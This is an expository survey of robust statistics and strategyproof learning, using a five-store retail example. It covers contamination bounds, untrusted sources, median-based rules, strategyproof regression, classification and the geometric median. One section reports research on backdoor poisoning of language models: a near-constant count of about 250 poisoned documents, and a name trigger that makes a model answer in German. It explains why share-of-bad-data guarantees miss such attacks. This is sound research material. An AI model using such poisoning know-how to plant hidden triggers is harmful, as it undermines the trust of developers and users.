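For normal data, a gap remains between an error of ε√log(1/ε) and the minimum possible error, which is of order ε. Any Statistical Query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through averages, would need more than polynomial time to close this gap against an opponent who replaces points. This result relies on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to these algorithms.

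Filtering has also worked on real data. Genetic data from Europeans, reduced to two dimensions, produce a recognisable map of Europe. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that filtering recovered the map from data with added noise.

### The limit for classification

Classification has a similar lower limit on error. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that, for almost every class of functions, no learner can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, where an opponent controls a randomly chosen fraction η of the training examples.

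Suppose a ninth of all email is one particular newsletter, and a spam filter has to learn whether people want it. An opponent who controls 10 per cent of the training examples makes each of them a copy of the newsletter with the wrong label. Honest copies make up a ninth of the other 90 per cent, which is also 10 per cent of the total. The training data then contains equal numbers of copies with each label, and the filter cannot tell which are honest. If it picks the wrong label, it misclassifies a ninth of future email, or 11.1 per cent. If 10 per cent of the labels were instead flipped at random, a clear majority of the copies would still have the correct label.

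A small group can fare badly even when the overall error is low. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that malicious noise can leave a learner with a classifier that is as accurate as possible overall but treats two groups very differently. The unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. For example, an opponent who controls 1 per cent of the data has a fifth as many examples as a group that makes up 5 per cent of it.

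### What the errors can depend on

An opponent who sees everyone else's data before submitting is only slightly more dangerous than one who has to commit in advance, as long as both can only add points. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. The learner can collect more data than it needs and run its algorithm on a random subset. The opponent does not know which points the subset will contain, so tailoring the bad points to the sample brings little advantage. Huber's model, malicious noise and the addition of points by an opponent who has seen the sample are therefore equivalent, apart from a polynomial increase in the data required. For opponents who can also delete points, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar result for Statistical Query algorithms and leave the general case open.

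The floor of order ε applies even in Huber's model, where the opponent commits to H before the sample is drawn, so it does not arise from the opponent seeing the sample. To get below it, the learner needs some other restriction on the errors.

One possibility is that the errors cannot depend on a random choice the learner makes. Suppose head office is testing two window displays. One raises a store's weekly sales by β above normal, and the other lowers them by β. A coin toss decides which display each store uses each week. Head office reverses the sign of every report from the second display, so that an accurate report equals β plus ordinary variation. An error of +50 fixed before the toss becomes +50 or −50 with equal probability. The errors therefore fall evenly on both sides of β, and the median of the adjusted reports converges to β even if 60 per cent of the reports contain errors, provided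 the other 40 per cent are accurate. The method would fail if managers knew the result of the toss, because they could put all the errors on one side.

Another possibility is to restrict the form of the errors. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas and Iakovidis, 2025) studies data in which each bad point has the same normal variation as a good one but a different centre, which can be anywhere. A sound thermometer in the wrong room would produce this kind of error, and so would a provider who measures honestly and then adds a markup. Consistent estimation is possible as long as fewer than half the points are bad. The model rules out the bad data that made Y ambiguous, which all lay on one side of zero with a sharp edge, because points with normal variation spread to both sides.

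Earlier methods for this model needed computing time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas and Iakovidis give the first fast algorithm that tolerates a constant fraction of bad points. Consistency had also been shown for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies which other distributions allow consistent estimation.

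### Knowing who sent what

The bounds so far treat data points as unconnected, but a learner often knows which points came from the same provider. Suppose each provider sends a batch of k observations, and a fraction ε of the providers are bad. The learner can average each batch and take the median of the averages. Honest providers' averages have a standard deviation of only σ/√k, so the largest shift at ε = 10 per cent falls from 0.14σ to 0.14σ/√k. With 100 observations per provider, that is 0.014σ. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant established an error of the same order, ε/√k, for estimating the probabilities of a set of discrete outcomes from untrusted batches.

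The improvement depends on honest providers drawing from the same distribution. If their true averages differ, larger batches don't remove the differences. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove that the average over honest sites may then be impossible to determine, even if every honest site reports its exact value. Suppose three stores report 3, 5 and 7, and exactly one report is false. If the 3 is false, the honest average is 6, and if the 7 is false, it is 4. Any single answer is off by at least 1 in one of these two cases. Wu and Shi avoid the problem by assuming that honest sites share the parameter of interest and differ only in other respects. Zara's head office could not assume this, since its stores need different quantities.

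### When most of the data are bad

If half of the data are bad, the bad half can be a copy of the good half with every value shifted by the same amount. No method can then tell which half is real. Well over half of the Mechanical Turk responses that Xu and Malkin collected may be bad.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) offers two ways to learn when only a fraction α of the data is good. In the first, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The length of the list depends on 1/α, not on the amount of data. The idea is that bad points close to the good ones can bias the answer only slightly, while those far away form separate clusters, each of which adds an answer to the list.

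In the second setting, the learner also has a few verified points and needs only about log m of them to choose among m candidate answers. When the learner estimates the mean, the error is of order σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 per cent good data, σ/√α is 2.2σ. In one dimension this is poor, because a single verified point would usually be closer to the mean. In 100 dimensions, a single verified point can be about 10σ away, so the untrusted data improve the estimate considerably.

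Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use trusted data to decide how much weight to give each source. For each source, they find the candidate function whose average loss on that source differs most from its average loss on the trusted set. The larger the difference, the less weight the source gets, although the method also favours spreading weight over many sources to avoid wasting data. It does not require a majority of the sources to be good. In their experiments, it did better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every type and amount of corruption they tried. But an honest source also loses weight if its data differ from the trusted set, as the store that needs 18 would if the trusted data came from smaller stores.

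Both approaches require somebody to establish the truth for at least a few cases. For products that sell out, Zara might have no such cases.

### Is the share of bad data the right measure?

All of these guarantees depend on what share of the data or providers is bad. Experiments with language models suggest that this share is a poor guide for backdoor attacks, which make a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

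Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, but the backdoor worked about equally well. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

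By the formula for the median, a 0.00016 per cent share of bad data could move an estimate by only two millionths of a standard deviation. The experiments are consistent with that bound, which concerns performance on the data as a whole, because the backdoored models behaved normally on ordinary text. The trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nearly all the documents that contain it are bad. Adding clean documents without the trigger lowers the overall share of bad data but not the share among documents with the trigger. The low overall share is therefore misleading, as it was in the fairness result, where the bad data were few overall but numerous compared with a small group.

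Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. On their own, these examples had no effect. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts containing the name and to none of the prompts without it. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

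Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained only on poisoned examples, either the name or the task itself could explain the unusual behaviour, and that clean examples without the name remove this ambiguity. The effect appeared only with a minimum number of poisoned examples, though, and a second model learned the behaviour from poisoned data alone once there was enough of it.

In robust statistics, the worst-case damage never falls as ε rises, because an opponent who can corrupt more data can always choose to corrupt less. That holds for the best attack at each ε, whereas Clarke and colleagues varied the share of one kind of poison. But a learner who checks each provider's data separately, by training on it and testing the result, could approve a data set that does harm only when combined with honest data from other providers.

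## Can a learning rule make honesty the best choice without payments?

A store can gain by misreporting if the five stores are sent the mean of their reports, but not if they are sent the median. For example, the store that needs 4 can lower the mean from 7 to 6.2 by reporting 0, while no false report from that store would bring the median closer to 4.

So at least one rule makes honesty the best choice without payments. Economists worked out decades ago which other rules do this for a single number. Computer scientists have since looked for similar rules in regression and classification, and measured how much accuracy a learner loses by using them.

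### Medians with fixed votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the strategyproof rules that choose a point on a line and treat providers alike. Each rule takes the median of the n reports together with n + 1 numbers that the learner fixes in advance. Economists call these numbers phantoms because they act like the votes of people who do not exist.

With five stores there are six phantoms, and the result is the sixth of 11 numbers in order. Different phantoms give very different rules:

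- Three phantoms at 0 and three at 20 cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median, 5.
- Five at 0 and one at 20 give the smallest report, 2.
- Six at 10 give 10, whatever the stores report.
- Phantoms at 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 give 6.

The evenly spread phantoms do well here. Sending 6 gives a total squared error of 165, compared with 180 for the median and 160 for the mean.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain where the phantoms come from. Under a strategyproof rule, a store that needs less than the result could report 0 without changing the result, and a store that needs more could report 20 without changing it. The whole rule is therefore determined by its results when every store reports either 0 or 20. If the rule treats stores alike, these results depend only on how many stores report 20. That number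 can be anything from 0 to 5, and the six phantoms are the results in those six cases.

When the phantoms are evenly spread, the result in these extreme cases equals the mean. If two stores report 20 and three report 0, every store gets 8. Jennings and colleagues prove that this rule has the lowest expected squared error of any strategyproof rule when each provider's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale.

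Moulin's theorem covers rules under which honesty is best for every single-peaked preference, including that of a store that minds a shortage more than a surplus. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that other rules also become strategyproof if a shortage and a surplus of the same size are always equally bad. For example, head office could send a single store either 0 or 10, whichever is closer to its report. A store that needs 4 gets 0 if it is honest, and it can't gain by lying if only the size of the gap between need and delivery matters. But if being 4 short is worse for the store than having 6 too many, it would rather have 10, so it reports 6.

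### Fitting a model to private labels

In regression, each provider gets its own prediction. Suppose head office knows each store's floor area and past sales, and fits a linear function that predicts need from these public features. Each store reports one label, its stated need, and wants its own prediction to be close to its true need.

Dekel and colleagues proved that minimising the total absolute error is group strategyproof in this setting. The set of candidate functions must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. The learner must also break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the smallest function.

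The proof relies on absolute error pulling the fit towards every report with the same force, however far away the report is. Suppose some stores lie, the fit changes, and no liar ends up worse off. A liar whose prediction fell must have had a true need below the old prediction. We can assume that its false report was also below the old prediction, because replacing that report with the new prediction would not change the new fit. The lie and the truth therefore pull the old fit in the same direction with the same force. The same is true of every other liar, so the old fit still has the lowest total error and the tie-break selects it again. This contradicts the assumption that the fit changed, so any coalition that changes the fit must include a liar who ends up worse off.

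Under squared error, reports further from the fit have more influence on it, so providers can shift it in their favor by exaggerating. Dekel and colleagues show that under this loss, any provider whose label the model does not fit exactly can gain by lying, as long as some candidate function would fit that label. The same is true of any convex loss whose slope grows without limit.

Losses that grow more slowly than absolute error can also fail to make honesty the best choice. Suppose the learner fits a single number to reports of 1, 2, 4 and 6 by minimising the sum of the square roots of its distances from them. The result is 2. If the provider whose true value is 6 reports a more moderate 4 instead, the result rises to 4, which is closer to that provider's true value.

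Chen and colleagues extended the result on absolute error to learners that give providers different weights, as long as the weights depend only on public features, and to learners that add a convex penalty for complex functions. The result does not extend to learners that penalise overestimates and underestimates at different rates, as quantile regression does. Any fixed percentile of the reports is strategyproof when the learner estimates a single number. With features, however, they give an example in which a provider gains by lying when the learner fits the 40th percentile.

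### Resistant lines and hyperplanes

The resistant line that Perote and colleagues tested belongs to a different family of strategyproof rules. It passes through the middle of the reports in a low-income group and in a high-income group. Chen and colleagues extended this idea to any number of features. To fit d coefficients, the learner forms d groups and chooses the function that passes through a fixed percentile of the reports in each group.

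The learner must form the groups so that, whenever two fits differ, one is above the other at every point in at least one group. Suppose a coalition misreports its labels and the new fit raises every prediction in some group. For the new fit to pass through the set percentile of that group, a member whose true label was at or below the old fit must have reported a higher value. That member's prediction is now further from the truth, so these rules are also group strategyproof.

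Chen and colleagues also found two counterexamples to an earlier claim that a broader family of line-fitting rules is strategyproof. They left open whether a learner with three or more coefficients can always form groups that each contain a sizeable share of the providers. This matters because providers outside the groups have no influence on the fit.

When the learner estimates a single number, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof, but this is not true of regression. Suppose two providers have different features, and the learner fits a line that predicts each provider's label to be whatever the other reported. Neither can affect its own prediction, so neither gains by lying alone. But if each reports the other's true label, both get the predictions they want.

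### The price of honesty

Compared with the mean, the median does worst on squared error when reports split almost evenly between two values. If 51 providers report 0 and 50 report 1, the median is 0 and its total squared error is 50. The mean is 0.495 and its total squared error is 25.2. The median's error is 1.98 times the mean's, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of providers grows.

For regression, Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a squared error less than twice the optimum. In their proof, one provider has unusual features and all the others report 0. If this provider's label is Y, the best fit has a squared error of Y²/2, while any line through Y has a squared error of at least Y². When the other reports are fixed, any strategyproof rule predicts the label this provider reports if it lies within some interval, and the nearest end of the interval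 otherwise. If the upper end is positive, a provider whose label lies there gets an exact fit, so the squared error is at least twice the optimum. If the upper end is zero or below, a provider with a label of 1 gets a prediction of 0 or less, so the squared error is at least 1, while the optimum is 1/2.

The best guarantee at the time was much weaker. Minimising absolute error gives a squared error of at most n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of providers, and it can come close to that limit. For example, head office might predict the need for a product at one large store and 11 kiosks as a multiple of floor area. The store has ten times the floor area of a kiosk and needs 10 units, and the kiosks need none. Predicting 0 for everyone gives a total absolute error of 10, while predicting 10 for the store and 1 for each kiosk gives 11. The rule therefore predicts 0 for everyone,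 with a squared error of 100, about ten times the lowest possible value of 9.9.

Huang and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by changing the weights. A provider's leverage, τ, is how much its least-squares prediction rises when its report rises by 1. Leverage depends only on public features, and all the providers' leverages add up to d, the number of coefficients. The rule weights each provider's absolute error by √τ and minimises the sum. In the example, the store's leverage is 0.90 and each kiosk's is 0.009, so the store's error counts ten times as much as a kiosk's. The rule then fits the store exactly, and its squared error is 11, close to the optimum.

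This rule's approximation ratio is at most d + 1. In the proof, r* is the list of errors under least squares, and r̂ is the list under the weighted rule. The squares of the errors in r* add up to OPT. The length of a list is the square root of its sum of squares.

1. Split any list of errors into two perpendicular parts, one that the learner can change by choosing other coefficients and one that it cannot. Least squares removes the changeable part entirely, so r* is the fixed part. The same fixed part appears in r̂ and contributes OPT to its squared error.
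2. If provider i has an error of 1 and everyone else has none, the changeable part has length √τᵢ. For any list of errors, the changeable part is therefore no longer than W, the total of √τᵢ times each absolute error.
3. The rule minimises W, so W(r̂) is at most W(r*).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W(r*) is at most the square root of the total leverage times the length of r*, which is √d × √OPT.
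5. The changeable part of r̂ therefore has a squared length of at most d × OPT. Adding the fixed part gives (d + 1) × OPT.

Huang and colleagues chose the weights, and ChatGPT derived the bound. They also prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. When the rule estimates a single number, d is 1, every provider has the same leverage, and the rule is the median, with a ratio of 2. With ten coefficients, the ratio is 11. The best ratio that a deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee therefore depends on the number of coefficients, not on the number of providers.

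The median's loss of accuracy can be far smaller in ordinary data. If 100 providers have true values that follow a bell curve, the median's total squared error is on average only about 0.6 per cent above the mean's. The median's variance as an estimate of the centre is 57 per cent higher than the mean's, but that difference is small compared with the spread of the providers' values. A high ratio of the median's error to the mean's requires unusual data, such as two camps of nearly equal size.

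### Lotteries

A learner can sometimes reduce the worst-case loss in accuracy by making the outcome partly random. Suppose head office tosses a coin. On heads it sends everyone the mean of the five reports, and on tails it sends everyone one of the reports, picked at random.

If the store that needs 4 reports 0, the mean moves 0.8 closer to its need, an expected gain of 0.4. But there is a one in ten chance that head office picks this store's report and gives it 0 instead of 4, an expected loss of 0.4. The store therefore gains nothing by lying. The expected total squared error is 240, exactly 1.5 times the optimum. The median does better on these five stores, with an error of 180. The lottery is better only in the worst case, where its expected error is still 1.5 times the optimum and the median's is close to 2 times.

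Whether lying benefits the store depends on how it values errors. If it wants to minimise its squared error instead of its absolute error, the same lie brings an expected gain of 2.08 and an expected loss of 1.6, so the store does better by lying. Head office could make honesty the best choice again by always sending a randomly chosen report, but the expected total squared error would then be 320, twice the optimum.

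Huang and colleagues show that the same pattern holds in regression. Their lottery picks about half as many providers as there are coefficients, favouring sets of providers with varied features. It then fits the picked providers' reports exactly and, subject to that, minimises squared error over all providers. A provider who lied loses if picked, and the exact fits reduce the influence of those not picked. If providers care about absolute error, the ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d, rounded up, and this is the lowest ratio any lottery can guarantee. If they care about squared error, no lottery can guarantee a ratio below d + 1.

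| Coefficients (d) | Best fixed rule, or best lottery if providers care about squared error | Best lottery if providers care about absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The improvement for absolute error is large, but it requires a stronger assumption. A fixed strategyproof rule works for any single-peaked preference, so the learner needn't know how much worse a large error is than a small one. To design the lottery, the learner has to know this, and it has to be the same for every provider.

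### Providers who hold many labels

Minimising absolute error can fail to make honesty the best choice when one provider supplies several labels and cares about its average error. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the learner fits a single number to labels from two providers. One provider's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0 and 1. There are three labels of each value, and the tie-break selects 0. If the first provider reports its 0 as a 1, the learner selects 1, and that provider's average error on its true labels falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

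Payments solve this problem for any loss function. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each provider the loss that the chosen fit causes the others. A provider's own loss plus its bill then equals the total loss, which the learner minimises if the provider is honest. Honesty is therefore the provider's best choice, and the learner gets the best possible fit. In the five-store example, where the learner fits the mean, reporting 0 reduces the squared error of the store that needs 4 by 4.16 but raises its bill by 7.36.

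This solution has weaknesses. Several providers can collude to lower one another's bills, and Dekel and colleagues point out that payments to and from internet users may be impractical. The learner must also be able to express a provider's loss in money.

Dekel and colleagues propose a method without payments, called project-and-fit. The learner finds the best fit for each provider separately, replaces the provider's labels with that fit's predictions, and then minimises absolute error over all providers' data. In the example, the first provider's labels become 1, 1 and 1 before the learner combines them with the others, so the provider gains nothing by lying.

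When the fit is a single number, this method is group strategyproof, and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum possible. At least half of the replaced labels are at or above the result. Each replaced label is the median of its provider's true labels, so at least half of that provider's true labels are at or above the replaced label. At least a quarter of all true labels are therefore at or above the result, and by the same argument at least a quarter are at or below it. Moving from the result to the best number brings the fit closer to at most three-quarters of the true labels and further from at least a quarter, which gives the factor of three. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a smaller factor.

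The method also works for lines through the origin but fails for lines with an intercept. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that for linear functions of two or more features, the only strategyproof rules that can reach every fit are dictatorships, which always choose one provider's favourite fit. That fit can be arbitrarily far from the optimum, so learners who want complex models from providers with many labels may have to pay those providers.

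A provider usually labels only a random sample of the cases it cares about, so a lie that does not help on the sample may still help on the rest. Dekel and colleagues show that, with high probability, no provider can gain more than ε from such a lie if each labels on the order of 1/ε² cases.

### Yes-or-no labels

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies the same problem for classifiers. If each provider has one label, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors is strategyproof. As before, this is no longer guaranteed when providers have several labels.

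In the simplest case, the learner has only two options. Meir and colleagues describe a committee of teaching assistants voting on a strike, where each member reports how many people in their department support it. If 60 per cent of the economics department opposes the strike, its representative can help that majority by reporting that everyone opposes it.

One remedy is to count all of a department's votes for the side that most of its members prefer. This rule is group strategyproof and has a ratio of 3, the best possible without randomness. Suppose one department has 51 supporters of the strike and 50 opponents, and another has 101 opponents. The rule counts 101 votes for the strike and 101 against. If the tie goes to the strike, 151 people are unhappy, compared with 51 if the strike is rejected. If the committee instead chooses each side with a probability proportional to the square of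 its votes under this count, the ratio falls to 2, the best any lottery can guarantee.

With more than two classifiers to choose from, the results are much worse. Suppose managers label the same 1,000 emails as work or spam, and the company trains one filter for everyone. The ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule grows in proportion to the number of managers. If the company instead picks one manager at random and trains the filter only on that manager's labels, the ratio is at most 3.

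This is because the number of disagreements between the chosen filter and another manager's labels is at most the sum of three counts: disagreements between the chosen filter and the chosen manager's labels, between those labels and the best common filter, and between the best common filter and the other manager's labels. The first count is no larger than the second, because the chosen filter is the best one for the chosen manager. Averaged over all the managers, each count is at most the optimum.

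For n managers with equal weight, the exact ratio is 3 − 2/n. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* proves that no strategyproof rule can do better, because any such rule must select a dictator at random. The learner therefore collects everyone's labels but uses only one manager's. In regression with one label per provider, by contrast, the learner can use all the reports.

### Using an outside forecast

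Strategyproof rules usually use only the providers' reports, but a learner often has other information. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) give the learner an outside guess at the best fit, which may be wrong. When the learner fits a single number, their method adds copies of this guess to the reports as extra votes and takes the median. These votes act like phantoms, so providers still have no reason to lie.

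The learner chooses a number γ between 0 and 2, where a lower γ means more votes for the guess. The total absolute error is at most 1 + γ times the optimum if the guess is right, and at most 1 + 4/γ times if it is wrong. At γ = 2 the learner ignores the guess, and both bounds are 3 times the optimum, as in project-and-fit. At γ = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 9 times the optimum. Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule achieves a better trade-off.

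For five stores, γ = 0.5 means three extra votes. If the forecast is 5, head office sends 5, which minimizes total absolute error. If the forecast is 18, the extra votes and the fifth store's report raise the result to 18, and the total absolute error is 55, compared with 18 when head office sends 5. The guarantee also assumes that the stores cannot influence the forecast. If head office bases its forecast on past requests, a manager could inflate this week's request to raise next week's forecast.

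Outside guesses are much less useful in classification. With more than two possible labellings, any lottery that achieves a ratio below 3 when the guess is right has a ratio that grows with the number of providers when the guess is wrong.

### Do the assumptions fit real providers?

These models assume that the learner knows the features, that preferences are single-peaked around the true label, and that the aim is to satisfy the providers rather than discover a fact. Meir and colleagues say their model has no "ground truth". One objection is that Zara, the standard example in this literature, fits these assumptions poorly.

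Caro and Gallien believed that Zara's managers over-ordered because their pay depended on sales. A manager who loses nothing from unsold stock wants as much as possible, so their favourite outcome is 20, whatever the store needs. Under the median, all five managers would report 20 and receive 20. A strategyproof rule gives providers a reason to report the output they want, which is the true label only if their preferences peak there. The guarantees also do not cover providers who can misstate features as well as labels.

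These models have few other requirements. Huang and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't have to pay anyone, verify labels or know what providers believe about one another. Many features, such as a store's location and floor area, are easy to check.

Chen and colleagues don't assume a true relationship behind the labels, but their incentive results also hold when the labels are noisy measurements of one. Once reports are honest, ordinary statistics applies. For example, minimising absolute error is consistent under standard conditions if errors in honest reports are as likely to be positive as negative. Chen and colleagues left open how efficient strategyproof regression is in this setting, although Caragiannis and colleagues had already answered the question for estimating a single number.

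The defence is weaker when the outcome people most want is not the true one. Zara could charge stores for unsold stock so that their managers want the right quantity, and the median would then give them no reason to misreport, but that charge is a payment.

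## Does resisting outliers also prevent manipulation?

A robust rule limits how far false reports can move the result, while a strategyproof rule ensures only that a provider can't bring the result closer to what it wants by lying, even if the lie can move the result a long way. The median has both properties, but many rules have only one, and rules with both are harder to find in several dimensions.

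### Four rules for five stores

Suppose head office sends every store the smallest of the five reports, which is 2. A store that needs more than 2 can only lower the result by lying, and the store that needs 2 already gets it, so no store gains by lying. But a single hostile report of 0 leaves every store with nothing. Jia (2026) points out in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that if reports had no lower limit, one report could lower the minimum by any amount.

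The trimmed mean has the opposite weakness. Head office drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three, 4, 5 and 6, to get 5. If the fifth store types 1,000 instead of 18, the result is still 5. But the store that needs 6 can report 9, which raises the average to the 6 it wants. Trimming doesn't remove the 9 because the fifth store's honest report of 18 is still the highest.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Can a store gain by lying? | False reports that can move the result any distance |
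|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| Mean | 7 | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| Minimum | 2 | No | 1 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | Yes | 2 of 5 |

The last column assumes that stores can report any number. The trimmed mean limits how far a lie can move the result, which stays between 3.7 and 9 whatever the fourth store reports. So a robust rule can reduce the effect of a strategic lie and still leave the store with a reason to lie.

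Moulin's medians with phantoms include the minimum, so a strategyproof rule can still be fragile. Jia adds three conditions to equal treatment of providers: the result must match the reports when they all agree, it must rise by the same amount when all reports rise by the same amount, and no single report may move it without limit. For five stores, the only strategyproof rules that meet these conditions are the second-lowest report, the median and the second-highest report. Two false reports can move the second-lowest or the second-highest any distance, but not the median, so the median is the most robust of the three.

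Chen and colleagues' example against fitting the 40th percentile in regression appears to be mistaken. In it, a provider with a feature of 13.9 and a true label of 7.4 supposedly gains by reporting 2,000. With honest labels, the best line passes through the points (23.0, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2) and predicts 1.6 for this provider. The true label is already above that line, and in quantile regression a report above the line pulls on it equally whether the report is 7.4 or 2,000, so the line doesn't move. A report below the line could only lower its prediction, moving it further from 7.4. The same reasoning applies to any provider and any percentile, as long as the learner breaks ties by a fixed rule. Moving away from the median reduces robustness somewhat, but it doesn't give providers a reason to lie.

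### The geometric median

Now suppose head office sends every store the same bundle of shirts and coats, and each store wants the bundle to be as close as possible to its own needs in straight-line distance. A common robust choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls the result towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out.

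No minority of colluding providers can move the geometric median arbitrarily far. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) shows this by adapting a proof from 1989. At a point far from the honest reports, they all pull in nearly the same direction, so a smaller number of colluders cannot balance them. If 40 providers out of 100 collude, the geometric median of all 100 reports stays within 1.34Δ of the honest providers' geometric median, where Δ is the distance from the honest median to the furthest honest report.

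On a line, a provider can pull only left or right, and an honest report already pulls the right way. With two products, a provider can also turn its pull slightly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show this with three voters, who could be these three stores:

- The first needs 4 shirts and 4 coats.
- The second needs so many shirts that it always pulls straight towards more shirts.
- The third needs 4 shirts and 8 coats.

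Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. If all three stores are honest, the pulls cancel at 5.15 shirts and 6 coats, which is 2.31 from what the third store needs. If the third store instead reports 5.15 shirts and 8 coats, the result moves to 5.73 shirts and 7 coats, and the distance falls to 2. Honesty therefore leaves the store 1.15 times as far from its target as lying does. The lie works because overstating its need for shirts directs more of the store's pull towards coats.

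A rule is α-strategyproof if a provider that reports honestly never ends up more than 1 + α times as far from its target as it would with its best lie. Ordinary strategyproofness is the case α = 0. For the geometric median, α would have to be at least 0.15 to cover the example of the three stores, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no α is large enough for every case.

The proof covers all the results that one provider can bring about. The provider can hold the result at a point only if the other providers' pulls there add up to a total of at most 1, because its own pull cannot be stronger than that. The points that meet this condition form the achievable set, and a provider who reports a point in the set gets exactly that point. Its best strategy is therefore to report the achievable point nearest to its target.

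An honest provider whose target is outside the achievable set gets a point on the set's edge, where its own pull balances the others. This is the nearest point to the target if the set is a circle, but usually not if it is a long ellipse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place a quarter of the other providers at each corner of a rectangle that is 2X wide and 2 high. With many providers, the achievable set is nearly an ellipse X² times as long as it is wide. When X is 10, a provider can get about five times closer to some targets by lying, and this factor grows without limit as X increases.

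The factor exaggerates the practical problem, because the achievable set shrinks as the number of providers grows. With 10,000 others, the provider in the proof gets within a millionth of a unit of its target by being honest, so it has almost nothing to gain by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that large factors require very precise targets, so strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. By contrast, the store that manipulated the trimmed mean gained a full unit, or 100 shirts.

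### Many providers and polarised reports

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove a positive result for the case where the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With enough providers, the geometric median is then very likely to be α-strategyproof, up to an arbitrarily small margin, for an α that depends on the distribution.

The possible gain from lying depends on how unevenly the others' average pull changes as the result moves in different directions. Let Λ be the rate of change in the direction where it is fastest, divided by the rate where it is slowest. The bound on the gain, 1 + α, is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) and at most Λ. If the distribution looks the same in every direction, Λ is 1 and lying brings no advantage in the limit. If Λ is 4, the bound is between 1.25 and 4, and if Λ is 100, it is between about 5 and 100.

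Λ is large when providers are polarised, for example when stores disagree widely about shirts but nearly agree about coats. The problem gets worse if they also care more about shirts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the dimensions before computing the geometric median, to weaken the pull along polarised dimensions. They leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

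They also predict a feedback effect. A strategic provider does best by reporting a point closer to the line along which the others are spread out. If many providers do this, their reports become flatter than their true needs, which raises Λ and strengthens the incentive to flatten them further. Providers might eventually ignore everything except the most polarised dimension. The positive theorem does not rule this out, because it takes the distribution of reports as given.

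The feedback remains a conjecture because the other voters in the simulation never responded. The simulation had a bloc with 1 per cent of the voting power, which shared one target and looked for the lie that would benefit it most. The bloc's gain rose as the distribution became more stretched.

### What Kim and Roush's theorem leaves

A learner who wants a strategyproof rule in two dimensions has few to choose from. In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984), Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush considered rules that treat providers alike and are continuous, meaning that a small change in the reports causes only a small change in the result. They proved that if providers care about straight-line distance, every strategyproof rule of this kind is a generalised coordinate-wise median. The learner chooses two perpendicular axes and, on each axis separately, takes the median of the reports and some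 fixed phantoms. The geometric median does not work this way, so it cannot be strategyproof.

Jia extended the result in 2026 to any number of dimensions, under the same conditions as on the line. The learner must choose a fixed set of perpendicular axes and, on each, take the report at a fixed rank that is neither the lowest nor the highest. A rule in several dimensions can therefore be both robust and strategyproof, but only if it treats each axis separately.

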